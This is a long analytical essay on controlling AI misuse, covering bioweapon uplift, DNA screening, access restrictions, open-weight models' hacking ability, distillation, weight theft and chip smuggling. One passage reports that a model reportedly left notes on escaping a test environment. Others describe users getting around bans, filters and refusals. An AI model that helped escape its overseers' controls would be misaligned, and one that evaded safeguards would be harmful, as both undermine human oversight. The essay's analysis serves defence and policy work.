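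AI models have only partly brought biological weapons within novices' reach. The trial suggests a modest benefit from models now over a year old, and the reanalysis suggests that newer ones would do better. Obtaining materials, testing a weapon and releasing it remain difficult, and neither study examined these steps. A sceptic can therefore reasonably doubt that today's chatbots put a biological weapon within an ordinary person's reach, but has much less reason to doubt that chatbots will do so in a few years.

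The sceptics' evidence is even less informative about experts. A trained virologist already has most of what the novices lacked, can spot many of a model's mistakes and may have legal access to dangerous agents. Experts are far fewer than novices, however, and hardly any of them want to kill anyone. GovAI's post urges researchers to begin piloting trials of how much AI helps experts, which are much harder to design and run than trials with novices.

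## How far the comparison with pandemics holds

AI might help someone cause a pandemic, but many people also see dangerous AI as itself like a pandemic risk, because it can spread easily to many people in many countries, as a germ does, whereas only a few states can build nuclear weapons. If they are right, governments should learn more from public health than from the Cold War.

### Who makes the comparison

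In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that Hendrycks runs, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The comparison is only about how serious the dangers are, and doesn't imply that AI spreads like a virus.

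Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already treated viruses as a proliferation problem. In testimony to Congress, Esvelt (2021) said that, as far as anyone knew, nobody yet had a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands of people were likely to acquire one in the near future. They would need to know of a virus that could start a pandemic and get an infectious sample. The careers group 80,000 Hours, introducing a later interview with him, contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which few people have both the knowledge and the material to make.

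Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, gives Washington and Beijing similar advice about AI. He argues that a hotline suits nuclear arsenals, which a few states keep in known places under a chain of command, but that most AI risk is different. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang would have preferred an early-warning system. He complains that the new US–China channel is, for now, little more than a line between two senior officials, with no standing body of technical experts.

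In *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff likens the break-in at Hugging Face to the unproven theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, because in both stories people cause harm through error and hubris. Because this comparison is between accidents, it is of little use in working out how to stop terrorists, although Rogoff also expects them to try to make weapons with open models.

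### Testing the likeness

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Pandemic viruses | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Very high | Almost nothing, since infected people make the copies | Almost nothing, but running it can be expensive |
| Harm from one release | Limited to the area of the blast and fallout | Can grow until it reaches most of the world | Depends on how many people misuse the model |
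| Crossing borders | Someone has to deliver the weapon | Travellers carry it without knowing | People download it or log in |
| Peaceful uses | Power and medicine | Research and vaccines | Most uses |
| Facilities | Large and conspicuous | One laboratory may be enough | Huge for training, often small for use |
| Finding the culprit | Usually easy after a missile attack | Hard | Easier if a provider kept records |

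AI models most resemble pathogens in that they can be copied. A developer who gives away a model still has it, unlike a government that gives away plutonium. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second. Models are harder to use than to copy, however, because the largest open ones need dozens of specialised processors to run, while a virus needs only human hosts.

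The comparison is weakest for a single release. If each infected person infects three others, one case becomes more than 88,000 after ten rounds of infection. Anthrax doesn't pass from person to person, so an anthrax attack stops growing when the attacker stops. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States infected 22 people, although officials put 32,000 on preventive antibiotics, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Most misuse of AI is like anthrax in this respect. A fraudster who wants twice as many victims needs twice as many conversations, even if AI makes each one cheap.

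Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, are the exception. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft, and did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. AI could make such worms easier to write. In September 2026 the Californian security company Calif showed that it could use AI tools to build "WeWorm", an attack on the Chinese app WeChat. Thorbecke recounts in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that the attack took over an account in seconds, and the victim saw only an incoming call from a contact.

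Viruses and AI models both cross borders easily, but people download models by choice because they are useful. Patients usually cooperate with doctors because they want to be rid of a virus. Few users want to give up a good model, so a ban has to overcome demand as well as supply.

Dual use causes much the same trouble in AI and biology. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* describes a biotechnology company that used AI to redesign the coat of a harmless virus so that it could carry DNA into the brain. The company hopes to treat conditions such as Huntington's disease, but the same kind of work could change which organ a dangerous virus attacks. In July 2026 the White House restricted "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more harmful. The policy replaced a limited list of pathogens with a judgement of what each project could lead to (Cobb,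 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). That judgement is much harder to make about a general AI model, which people will use for millions of different tasks, than about a single experiment.

South Africa's secret biological weapons programme, Project Coast, had about 20 scientists and 145 employees at its height, according to Daily Maverick's *Peace-driven science rises from the ashes of apartheid-era bioterrorism* (2026). A drug company of that size would attract no attention. A gang using a downloaded AI model is even less conspicuous, but training a frontier model takes large data centres, so it is closer to uranium enrichment than to biological weapons work in how hard it is to hide.

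Investigators can struggle for years to explain an outbreak. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Researchers later mapped where the victims had been and found that these places lay in a line downwind of a military plant. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group, thinks investigators are still not fully ready to identify who is behind the next biological attack, according to Homeland Security News Wire. A provider's account records can make AI misuse easier to trace, but they don't help when the attacker runs an open-weight model.

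### Where the comparison fails

A model file does nothing until somebody runs it. Every step of its spread involves a person or company that might obey a law, whereas a virus spreads without anyone deciding to pass it on. AI agents could weaken this difference if they were able to copy themselves. Rogoff writes that one of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident reportedly left notes on how future systems could escape OpenAI's test environment more easily. Spreading like a virus would be much harder than escaping a test environment, because a frontier model would need a rack of powerful processors wherever it copied itself. A small model that could hack well would spread more easily because it would need less hardware.

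Defenders can also use the same model as attackers, whereas a stolen sample of smallpox does nothing to protect a hospital. The tools that found the flaw in WeChat helped to remove it. Calif told Tencent, WeChat's owner, about the flaw, and Tencent fixed it quickly.

Software companies can usually respond much faster than vaccine makers, but in both fields getting the remedy to everyone can take longer than making it. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and American and British regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. People in many poorer countries waited far longer. A company can send a software patch around the world in a day. Microsoft released a patch two months before the WannaCry worm struck in May 2017, yet the worm still disrupted British hospitals that had not installed it.

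These differences are reassuring about hacking but not about biology. If someone uses AI to make a contagious virus, the harm is an actual pandemic. The virus will spread by itself, a copy of the model won't cure anyone, and no company can issue a patch that protects people from infection.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It binds 189 states but has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

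The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and was one of the three governments that held its official copies. Around the time it joined, it greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme. The Sverdlovsk accident happened four years after the treaty took effect, but other governments could not demand an inspection to establish its cause. Western officials learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

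The lack of inspections also meant that countries earned little trust by complying. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were still running one in secret. A small country could cheat as well. South Africa ratified the treaty in 1975 and began Project Coast in the 1980s.

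Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' commercial secrets. Both problems are real, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also make a weapon. South Africa, after its own experience, now campaigns for binding verification.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has some value. No government openly claims a right to biological weapons, and a state that wants them has to hide the work from its own allies and staff. But an AI treaty that relied on promises alone would probably fail in the same way. Inspectors could at least count AI chips, though this would help them monitor only the training of large models.

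### Screening orders for DNA

A scientist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it back. In 2002 researchers built poliovirus from scratch this way, and private companies began looking for ways to prevent misuse, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of an order matches, they check who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

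Screening DNA orders was voluntary in the United States for years. Gammack, the head of a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier who skips screening saves money and may win the orders that careful competitors refuse.

The White House issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised. Researchers who break the rules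 can lose funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and has large gaps. It does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, who presumably include most would-be terrorists. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, Esvelt notes that someone could split an order among suppliers, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that older benchtop machines remain in use. A later president could also revise or cancel the policy.

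Only Congress can require all gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to do this, S. 3741, in January 2026. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed in August and went to committee. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass them early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to American customers.

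Screening can work even if it is incomplete. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030 and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each of those caught 90% of dangerous orders, a supplier picked at random would stop a dangerous order 72% of the time. An attacker who placed the order with three suppliers at once would have a 63% chance of getting it from at least one, but a 98% chance of being flagged by at least one. So it matters a great deal that suppliers report what they catch and that attackers cannot find out which ones are lax.

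AI companies could copy the reporting as well as the screening. A user can split a project across several models, just as an attacker can split an order across several suppliers, and each company sees only its own part unless the companies share information.

AI has no single equivalent of the DNA supplier. A cloud company that rents out processors comes closest, since it can refuse a customer. But it normally doesn't inspect what its customers compute, whereas a DNA supplier reads a sequence before making it. A chip a customer has bought is more like a benchtop synthesiser, and engineers haven't yet built dependable controls into AI chips. Hacking may have no physical checkpoint at all, because the whole attack can take place on computers.

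Defending against AI-assisted biological weapons, though, doesn't require a new checkpoint, because DNA screening can stop an attacker whichever model he used, even a stolen or open-weight one. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They have little to lose by asking for rules on another industry, but they are right that these rules would help.

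DNA screening needs constant maintenance. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that AI could redesign some proteins so that screening software missed them, at least in computer tests. This biosecurity flaw was in software, so it could be patched, and the screening companies had sent out fixes before the study appeared.

### Delay, detect, defend

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt forecast that by 2032 tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to start a pandemic single-handedly. The forecast covers only information, and an attacker faces other barriers too. Each of the three steps in his plan for that world has some counterpart for AI.

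Esvelt wants to delay the threat through universal DNA screening and an end to experiments that identify which viruses could cause a pandemic. He told Congress that successfully predicting such viruses would increase the spread of these weapons at least a hundredfold, because others could then make the viruses themselves. For AI, delay means withholding the weights of dangerous models, which gives society time to adapt. It is harder to avoid creating the danger with AI. A virologist can skip one experiment and carry on with the rest of her work, but improving a model's ability to program usually improves its ability to hack too. Developers can still leave some texts on dangerous biology out of a model's training data.

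To detect an outbreak early, laboratories would sequence the genetic material in samples such as wastewater and look for anything growing exponentially. This could reveal a virus nobody had seen before. If infections double every four days, noticing an outbreak 20 days sooner means only one thirty-second as many people have caught it.

AI misuse leaves no common trace that officials could sample in this way. Providers can monitor their own customers, but misuse of open models usually becomes visible only when a victim reports it, and companies often prefer to keep break-ins quiet. Governments hide things too, as China did when it concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak for months in 2002 and 2003. Countries later adopted rules that require them to report possible international health emergencies within 24 hours. Yang's early-warning system would need a similar duty to report, which would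 work only if governments obeyed it.

It might be easier to start modestly, with technical exchanges. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want American and Chinese experts to share technical practices on common dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons misuse, and to leave export controls and open-source policy out of the talks. These exchanges could help both countries recognise an attack, but would not oblige either to admit one.

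Esvelt's last step is to keep food, water, power, policing and health care running while society eliminates the virus. He would give essential workers good respirators and install ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. Both work against many viruses, whether natural or designed. A *War on the Rocks* article also favours broad defences. Its author thinks AI can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent a wholly new one, so the best preparation is to be able to stop pandemics of known viruses.

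Defences against AI misuse, like those against pandemics, can be broad. A hospital that keeps offline backups and can work on paper for a week is better protected whichever model its attackers use. But preventing some people from catching a contagious disease also protects others, an advantage that most computer security lacks. If each infected person would infect three others, blocking slightly more than two thirds of infections makes the outbreak shrink, which protects even people who took no precautions. But if 70% of hospitals secure their computers against extortion, the other 30% are no safer, and criminals may concentrate on them. Worms are the exception because they spread from computer to computer, so one organisation's protection does much more for its neighbours.

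### Which lessons carry over

The pandemic comparison is more useful than the nuclear one for understanding small groups that use models anyone can download, but less useful for understanding the training of frontier models. Neither is much help with AI-enabled fraud, which has more in common with earlier fraud than with pandemics or nuclear weapons.

The most useful lesson from biology is to have some protections that don't depend on the model, such as DNA screening and respirators. Biology also shows the limits of treaties, since a state can sign a ban and continue a secret programme. The goal of elimination carries over least well. Public health workers eradicated smallpox by 1980, but nobody could find every copy of a published model.

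An old model becomes less useful to hackers as companies fix the flaws it can find. But if it can give sound advice on making a virus, that advice will not become less dangerous until there are defences against the virus. Smallpox has become more dangerous since 1980, because most people born since then have never had the vaccine.

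## Whether access to AI models can be restricted

Whether companies and governments can restrict access to an AI model depends mostly on whether its weights have stayed on the developer's computers. A company that hosts a model can turn down a suspicious request, just as a DNA supplier can turn down a suspicious order, but neither can stop someone who already has a copy from using it.

### Blocks, checks and bans

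Besides filters and bans, providers of hosted models block connections from countries they don't serve and check customers' identities.

Anthropic does not check every user's identity, but it can require proof when an account shows warning signs, such as resale or use from China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that don't provide this proof. Most customers therefore don't have to prove who they are, but an impostor who shows none of these signs may not have to either.

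A provider may know where a connection comes from but not who is using it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to get licences before letting foreigners use its two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

Filters have had the clearest success. The researcher who wanted to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the filters on Anthropic's stronger models left only Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5 for the work. The filters limited how much AI could contribute to the research, though they didn't stop it, even after the regional block had failed.

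Bans have worked less well. The operator of the platform for life scientists returned within days of his ban, even though Anthropic had worked with partners to take down the networks that carried his traffic. Within weeks he was developing the platform again under new identities, and his customers had kept their access to Claude.

A ban keeps a user out only until he finds a way back in. Suppose a provider takes 30 days to notice and ban a reseller, who then needs three days to return. The reseller has access 91% of the time. If the provider notices within three days instead, he has access half the time. This hypothetical example shows why the number of closed accounts is a poor measure of how well bans work. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it can close them all together.

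Restricting access to AI models also makes it harder for the people excluded to keep their work secret. According to Anthropic, resellers often save their customers' conversations and sell them, so a weapons scientist who buys access this way has to trust a criminal with his research plans.

### Admitting only trusted users

A trusted-access programme limits a model, or its most dangerous abilities, to people the provider has vetted. OpenAI said it was preparing one for cybersecurity after its models' score on hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The programme, now called Daybreak, serves much the same purpose as Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that such programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological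 abilities.

Some evidence suggests that restricting access works. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse that Anthropic described in September 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic had also seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. But it had released these models only partway through the period it described, and it can report only the attempts it noticed.

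The programmes are also supposed to give defenders a head start. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a summary of a paper on 13 large American firms that got Mythos Preview in April. They disclosed about 120% more security flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms, but only about 40% more than expected from a comparison with 26 large firms from outside China. The smaller figure is probably more accurate, since the firms in that comparison are more alike. However, Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and they may have been about to put more effort into security anyway.

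### Why nobody can recall a published model

Nobody can recall the copies of a published model, and anyone who has a copy can train it to stop refusing requests. The copy also lacks the provider's filters and monitoring, because these are separate programs that run on the provider's computers.

People can often misuse an open model without retraining it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that testers met few refusals from recent open models and easily got past those they met. Licences also do little to prevent misuse. TechInformed reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a custom licence. The licence gives law-abiding companies terms to follow but does nothing to stop a criminal who has the model file.

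A developer can still delay publishing a model's weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai gave selected security partners controlled access to its GLM-5.3 model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company held back the weights while it finished its safety work. By mid-October the research organisation Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, so the delay seems to have lasted about two months at most.

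### What Kimi K3 could do

The best public test of a powerful open model is a July 2026 assessment of how well Kimi K3 could hack, run jointly by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart (CAISI, 2026).

In one test, AI models had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten.

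The other test gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model had to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Some exploits only crash the browser, others let the attacker read and change the computer's memory, and the most serious let the attacker run any code. Kimi K3 wrote no exploits of the most serious kind, while the most capable closed models wrote them for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

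Kimi K3 did much worse than the closed models in these tests, as it did in the drone tests, but the results may overstate the gap for an ordinary attacker. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, whereas a paying customer would face them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of the attacks.

The network test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. Ten attempts is a very small sample, and one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 44%. The results support CAISI's modest conclusion that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if somebody tells it to and gives it initial access.

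A separate test by the security company Irregular suggests that open models still trail closed ones in long hacking operations. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 no publicly tested model could solve any of the company's long hacking scenarios. Closed models began solving some in early 2026, and the open model Kimi K3 did so that summer. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with staying on course through a long operation and recovering from setbacks. A skilled human operator could make up for some of that gap.

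### How far open models trail

Three organisations have recently measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. A lag of six months means the best open model scores about as well as the best closed model did six months earlier. AISI used its own hacking tasks and simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives results for general ability and, separately, for cyber tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research that compared models with ten security professionals.

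| Ability | Measured by | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | To October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber | AISI | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber | Lyptus Research | Early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Cyber | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

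The lag on cyber tasks seems to be somewhat longer than the general lag, and all the 2026 estimates fall between four and seven months. It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had shrunk, but Epoch AI's later figure is at the top of AISI's range, and the two used different tests.

A lag of a few months can matter a great deal when abilities grow quickly. Lyptus found that the length of hacking tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling every 5.7 months. Open models trail the best closed models by the same 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks about half as long.

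On some tests the gap is smaller. In November 2026 the testing company Vals compared a restricted OpenAI model with an open DeepSeek model on two simulated break-ins. OpenAI's model met about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's 73%, according to Mediafax, which cites *WIRED*. In the harder scenario, where the model had to get from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek's 21. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek's for the price of one with OpenAI's. The extra attempts help only if the DeepSeek model fails by chance rather than because it lacks a skill that the attack needs.

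The lag also varies by skill, and judgements about it quickly become outdated. In mid-2026 Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said open models could find flaws cheaply but that none was close to Mythos at turning them into working exploits, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. That October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model started from fixes that were public but had not reached users, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. Even so, if a defender publishes a fix before sending it to users, anyone with a downloaded model and about $1,000 may now be able to exploit the flaw in the meantime.

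In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier. A state agency or a well-funded gang can get frontier capabilities sooner, because it can rent enough hardware to run the largest open models.

### Iran and other users nobody can see

Hamdi Malik, in The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See*, writes that growing evidence shows Iran and its allies using AI, especially open-weight models, for warfare, repression and propaganda. Iran can run such a model on its own computers without an internet connection. In August 2026 an adviser to the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the force was preparing for operations on enemy territory far from Iran. Malik worries that the Guards will develop AI for these operations where no company can see it.

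The best-documented Iranian cases still involve Claude, because Anthropic could inspect the accounts. Malik infers from them how Iran may be using open models. This is reasonable, since an intelligence unit that would build surveillance tools with an American model would hardly hesitate to use a downloaded one. But the cases can't show how much Iran uses open models or how well those models work.

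Iranian users went to the trouble of evading Anthropic's controls, perhaps because open models weren't good enough for them, which would be reassuring. But some of them had free accounts and may simply have preferred not to buy the hardware to run an open model.

Investigators can sometimes find misuse of open models by studying attacks. Researchers at the security company Dream found that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reports. Such evidence appears only after an attack, and only if the attackers leave traces. Published cases will therefore overstate the share of misuse that involves hosted models. Mali's surveillance platform, for example, runs on local models, and outsiders know about it only because its builder used Claude to write the software.

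### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation works better when the stronger model shows its reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn the steps as well as the answer. This is why the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude particularly wanted its reasoning.

Anthropic gives figures for five of the seven laboratories. The daily averages below follow from its totals.

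| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (called Zhipu in China) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

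Detection alone did not stop Alibaba. Anthropic told two American senators in a letter of 10 June that it had counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. If the company counted the same way for both totals, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June. Anthropic may also have linked more accounts to Alibaba later, which would make the increase look larger than it was.

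Filters did better, at least for one product. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A filter can therefore protect one company's model while sending copiers to a competitor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, which should help them close such gaps.

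The Decoder has suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so weak at writing exploits. A model trained on another model's answers can't easily learn from answers the other model refuses to give. That fits Z.ai's trouble with Fable, but Moonshot might also have prioritized other skills over hacking.

China rejects the accusations. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson who called them groundless. The spokesperson said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In June Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder", according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against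 Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Both articles appeared in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

The complaint about double standards has some force. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, and Anthropic says the law allows it. But the defence that distillation is common doesn't address the thousands of fake accounts. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reported that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also accused six Chinese companies of mining American models since 2024. These agencies have their own sources, though they work for a government that is competing with China.

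Who is right about ownership matters little to the spread of dangerous abilities. Distillation probably helps open models nearly match closed ones sooner, although nobody has measured by how much. It is not the only reason they catch up, because Chinese laboratories also have skilled researchers.

Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and showed them its answers. One of those customers, probably linked to the Chinese army, was analysing camera footage of one person in Chengdu. Another was an IT operator handling data from a Russian defence agency. Anthropic would never knowingly have served either. Both thought they were using Chinese models, whose providers could presumably see their requests too. Whoever hosts a model can therefore see how it is used, but a Chinese company has no obligation to tell Washington what it sees.

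### Stolen weights

No developer appears to have publicly reported that a foreign government or a criminal gang has stolen a frontier model's weights.

In the known leaks of model weights, outsiders already had authorised copies, so nobody needed to break in. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an employee at one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. A trusted-access programme is therefore much safer if vetted users reach the model through the provider's computers and never receive the file. This counts against giving defenders private copies of the most dangerous models.

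The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a company that notices may keep quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal message boards, though reportedly not into the systems that held its models. The public learned of it from the press more than a year later.

Developers can slow the theft of a model by limiting how much data leaves their computers, and OpenAI lists controls on outgoing data among its defences. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes if each needs half a byte. A thief who could remove only 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm would need 140 days to steal a closed model of that size. An employee who can switch off the alarm could steal it faster, so developers also have to limit what any one person can do alone.

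### Time, visibility or denial

Developers come closest to denying outsiders access to a model when they keep it from the public, vet the few people who use it and protect the weights. Outsiders then cannot distil it or use it under a false name. But this lasts only until somebody else publishes a model that is nearly as good. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like its Mythos within six to 12 months, according to SC Media.

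Once a company opens a model to the public, restrictions mostly help it see how people use the model. Filters can still withhold the most dangerous help, but determined users will gain access, and the company's best hope is to notice them in its records of conversations. Nearly everything known about the Yemeni missile cell and the bird flu research comes from such records. They also contain the private conversations of millions of harmless people, and governments will want to read them too.

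For published models, all that restriction can buy is time before publication, which on cyber tasks currently means roughly four to seven months.

Providers can also be too strict. Blocking help that any open model would give hardly delays an attacker and may drive him to a model that nobody monitors. The strictest controls make most sense for abilities that no open model has yet. Once an open model has an ability, a provider may learn more by giving suspicious customers a weak model and watching what they ask than by refusing them.

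## Whether limits can be enforced across borders

Companies can restrict only their own products. Governments rely mainly on export controls to keep advanced AI from foreign armies and sanctioned states. These laws require a licence to transfer goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons. Officials designed them for physical goods and are now trying to apply them to computing power that customers rent from abroad. In June 2026 the United States briefly applied them to the use of a chatbot.

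### How a control on chips works

Chip controls are possible because few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The United States also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so a foreign factory that ignored American rules would risk losing tools and customers.

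An exporter applies to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence, stating who will receive the chips, where and for what purpose. It must also find out who owns the buyer and look for warning signs, such as a new company ordering a thousand servers. After delivery, officials can check serial numbers and visit the site to confirm that the chips are there, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains.

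Smugglers can get around these checks by inventing a customer, buying from a distributor that doesn't vet buyers, or relabeling the goods in a warehouse. They can also move servers after an inspection, so one that inspectors saw in Malaysia in March may be in China by April.

### Smugglers and middlemen

American prosecutors have described most of these methods. In the case behind the $160 million figure that Gomes cites, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Justice Department, middlemen told sellers the chips were for customers in the United States or places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently invented company. In a Florida case the next month, prosecutors charged four people in connection with 400 older Nvidia chips that went to China through Malaysia. The buyers had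 used a company whose name suggested it dealt in property.

Nobody knows how much smuggling the authorities miss. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers must rely largely on press reports and traders' claims. If each chip cost $30,000, the Texas network's $160 million would have bought about 5,300, less than 4% of the median estimate.

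Woodward and Rogoyski use a cluster of 100,000 processors as their unit of frontier computing in 2026. The median estimate of smuggled chips would therefore be enough for about one such cluster if a single buyer got them all. Smugglers tend to sell to many buyers in smaller lots, so smuggling probably helps companies that run models more than those that train the largest ones.

A middleman's business can look ordinary. Anthropic suspected a Moscow design bureau of getting European goods to Russian government and defence customers through third countries, but no single price enquiry or tender document would have seemed suspicious to a clerk.

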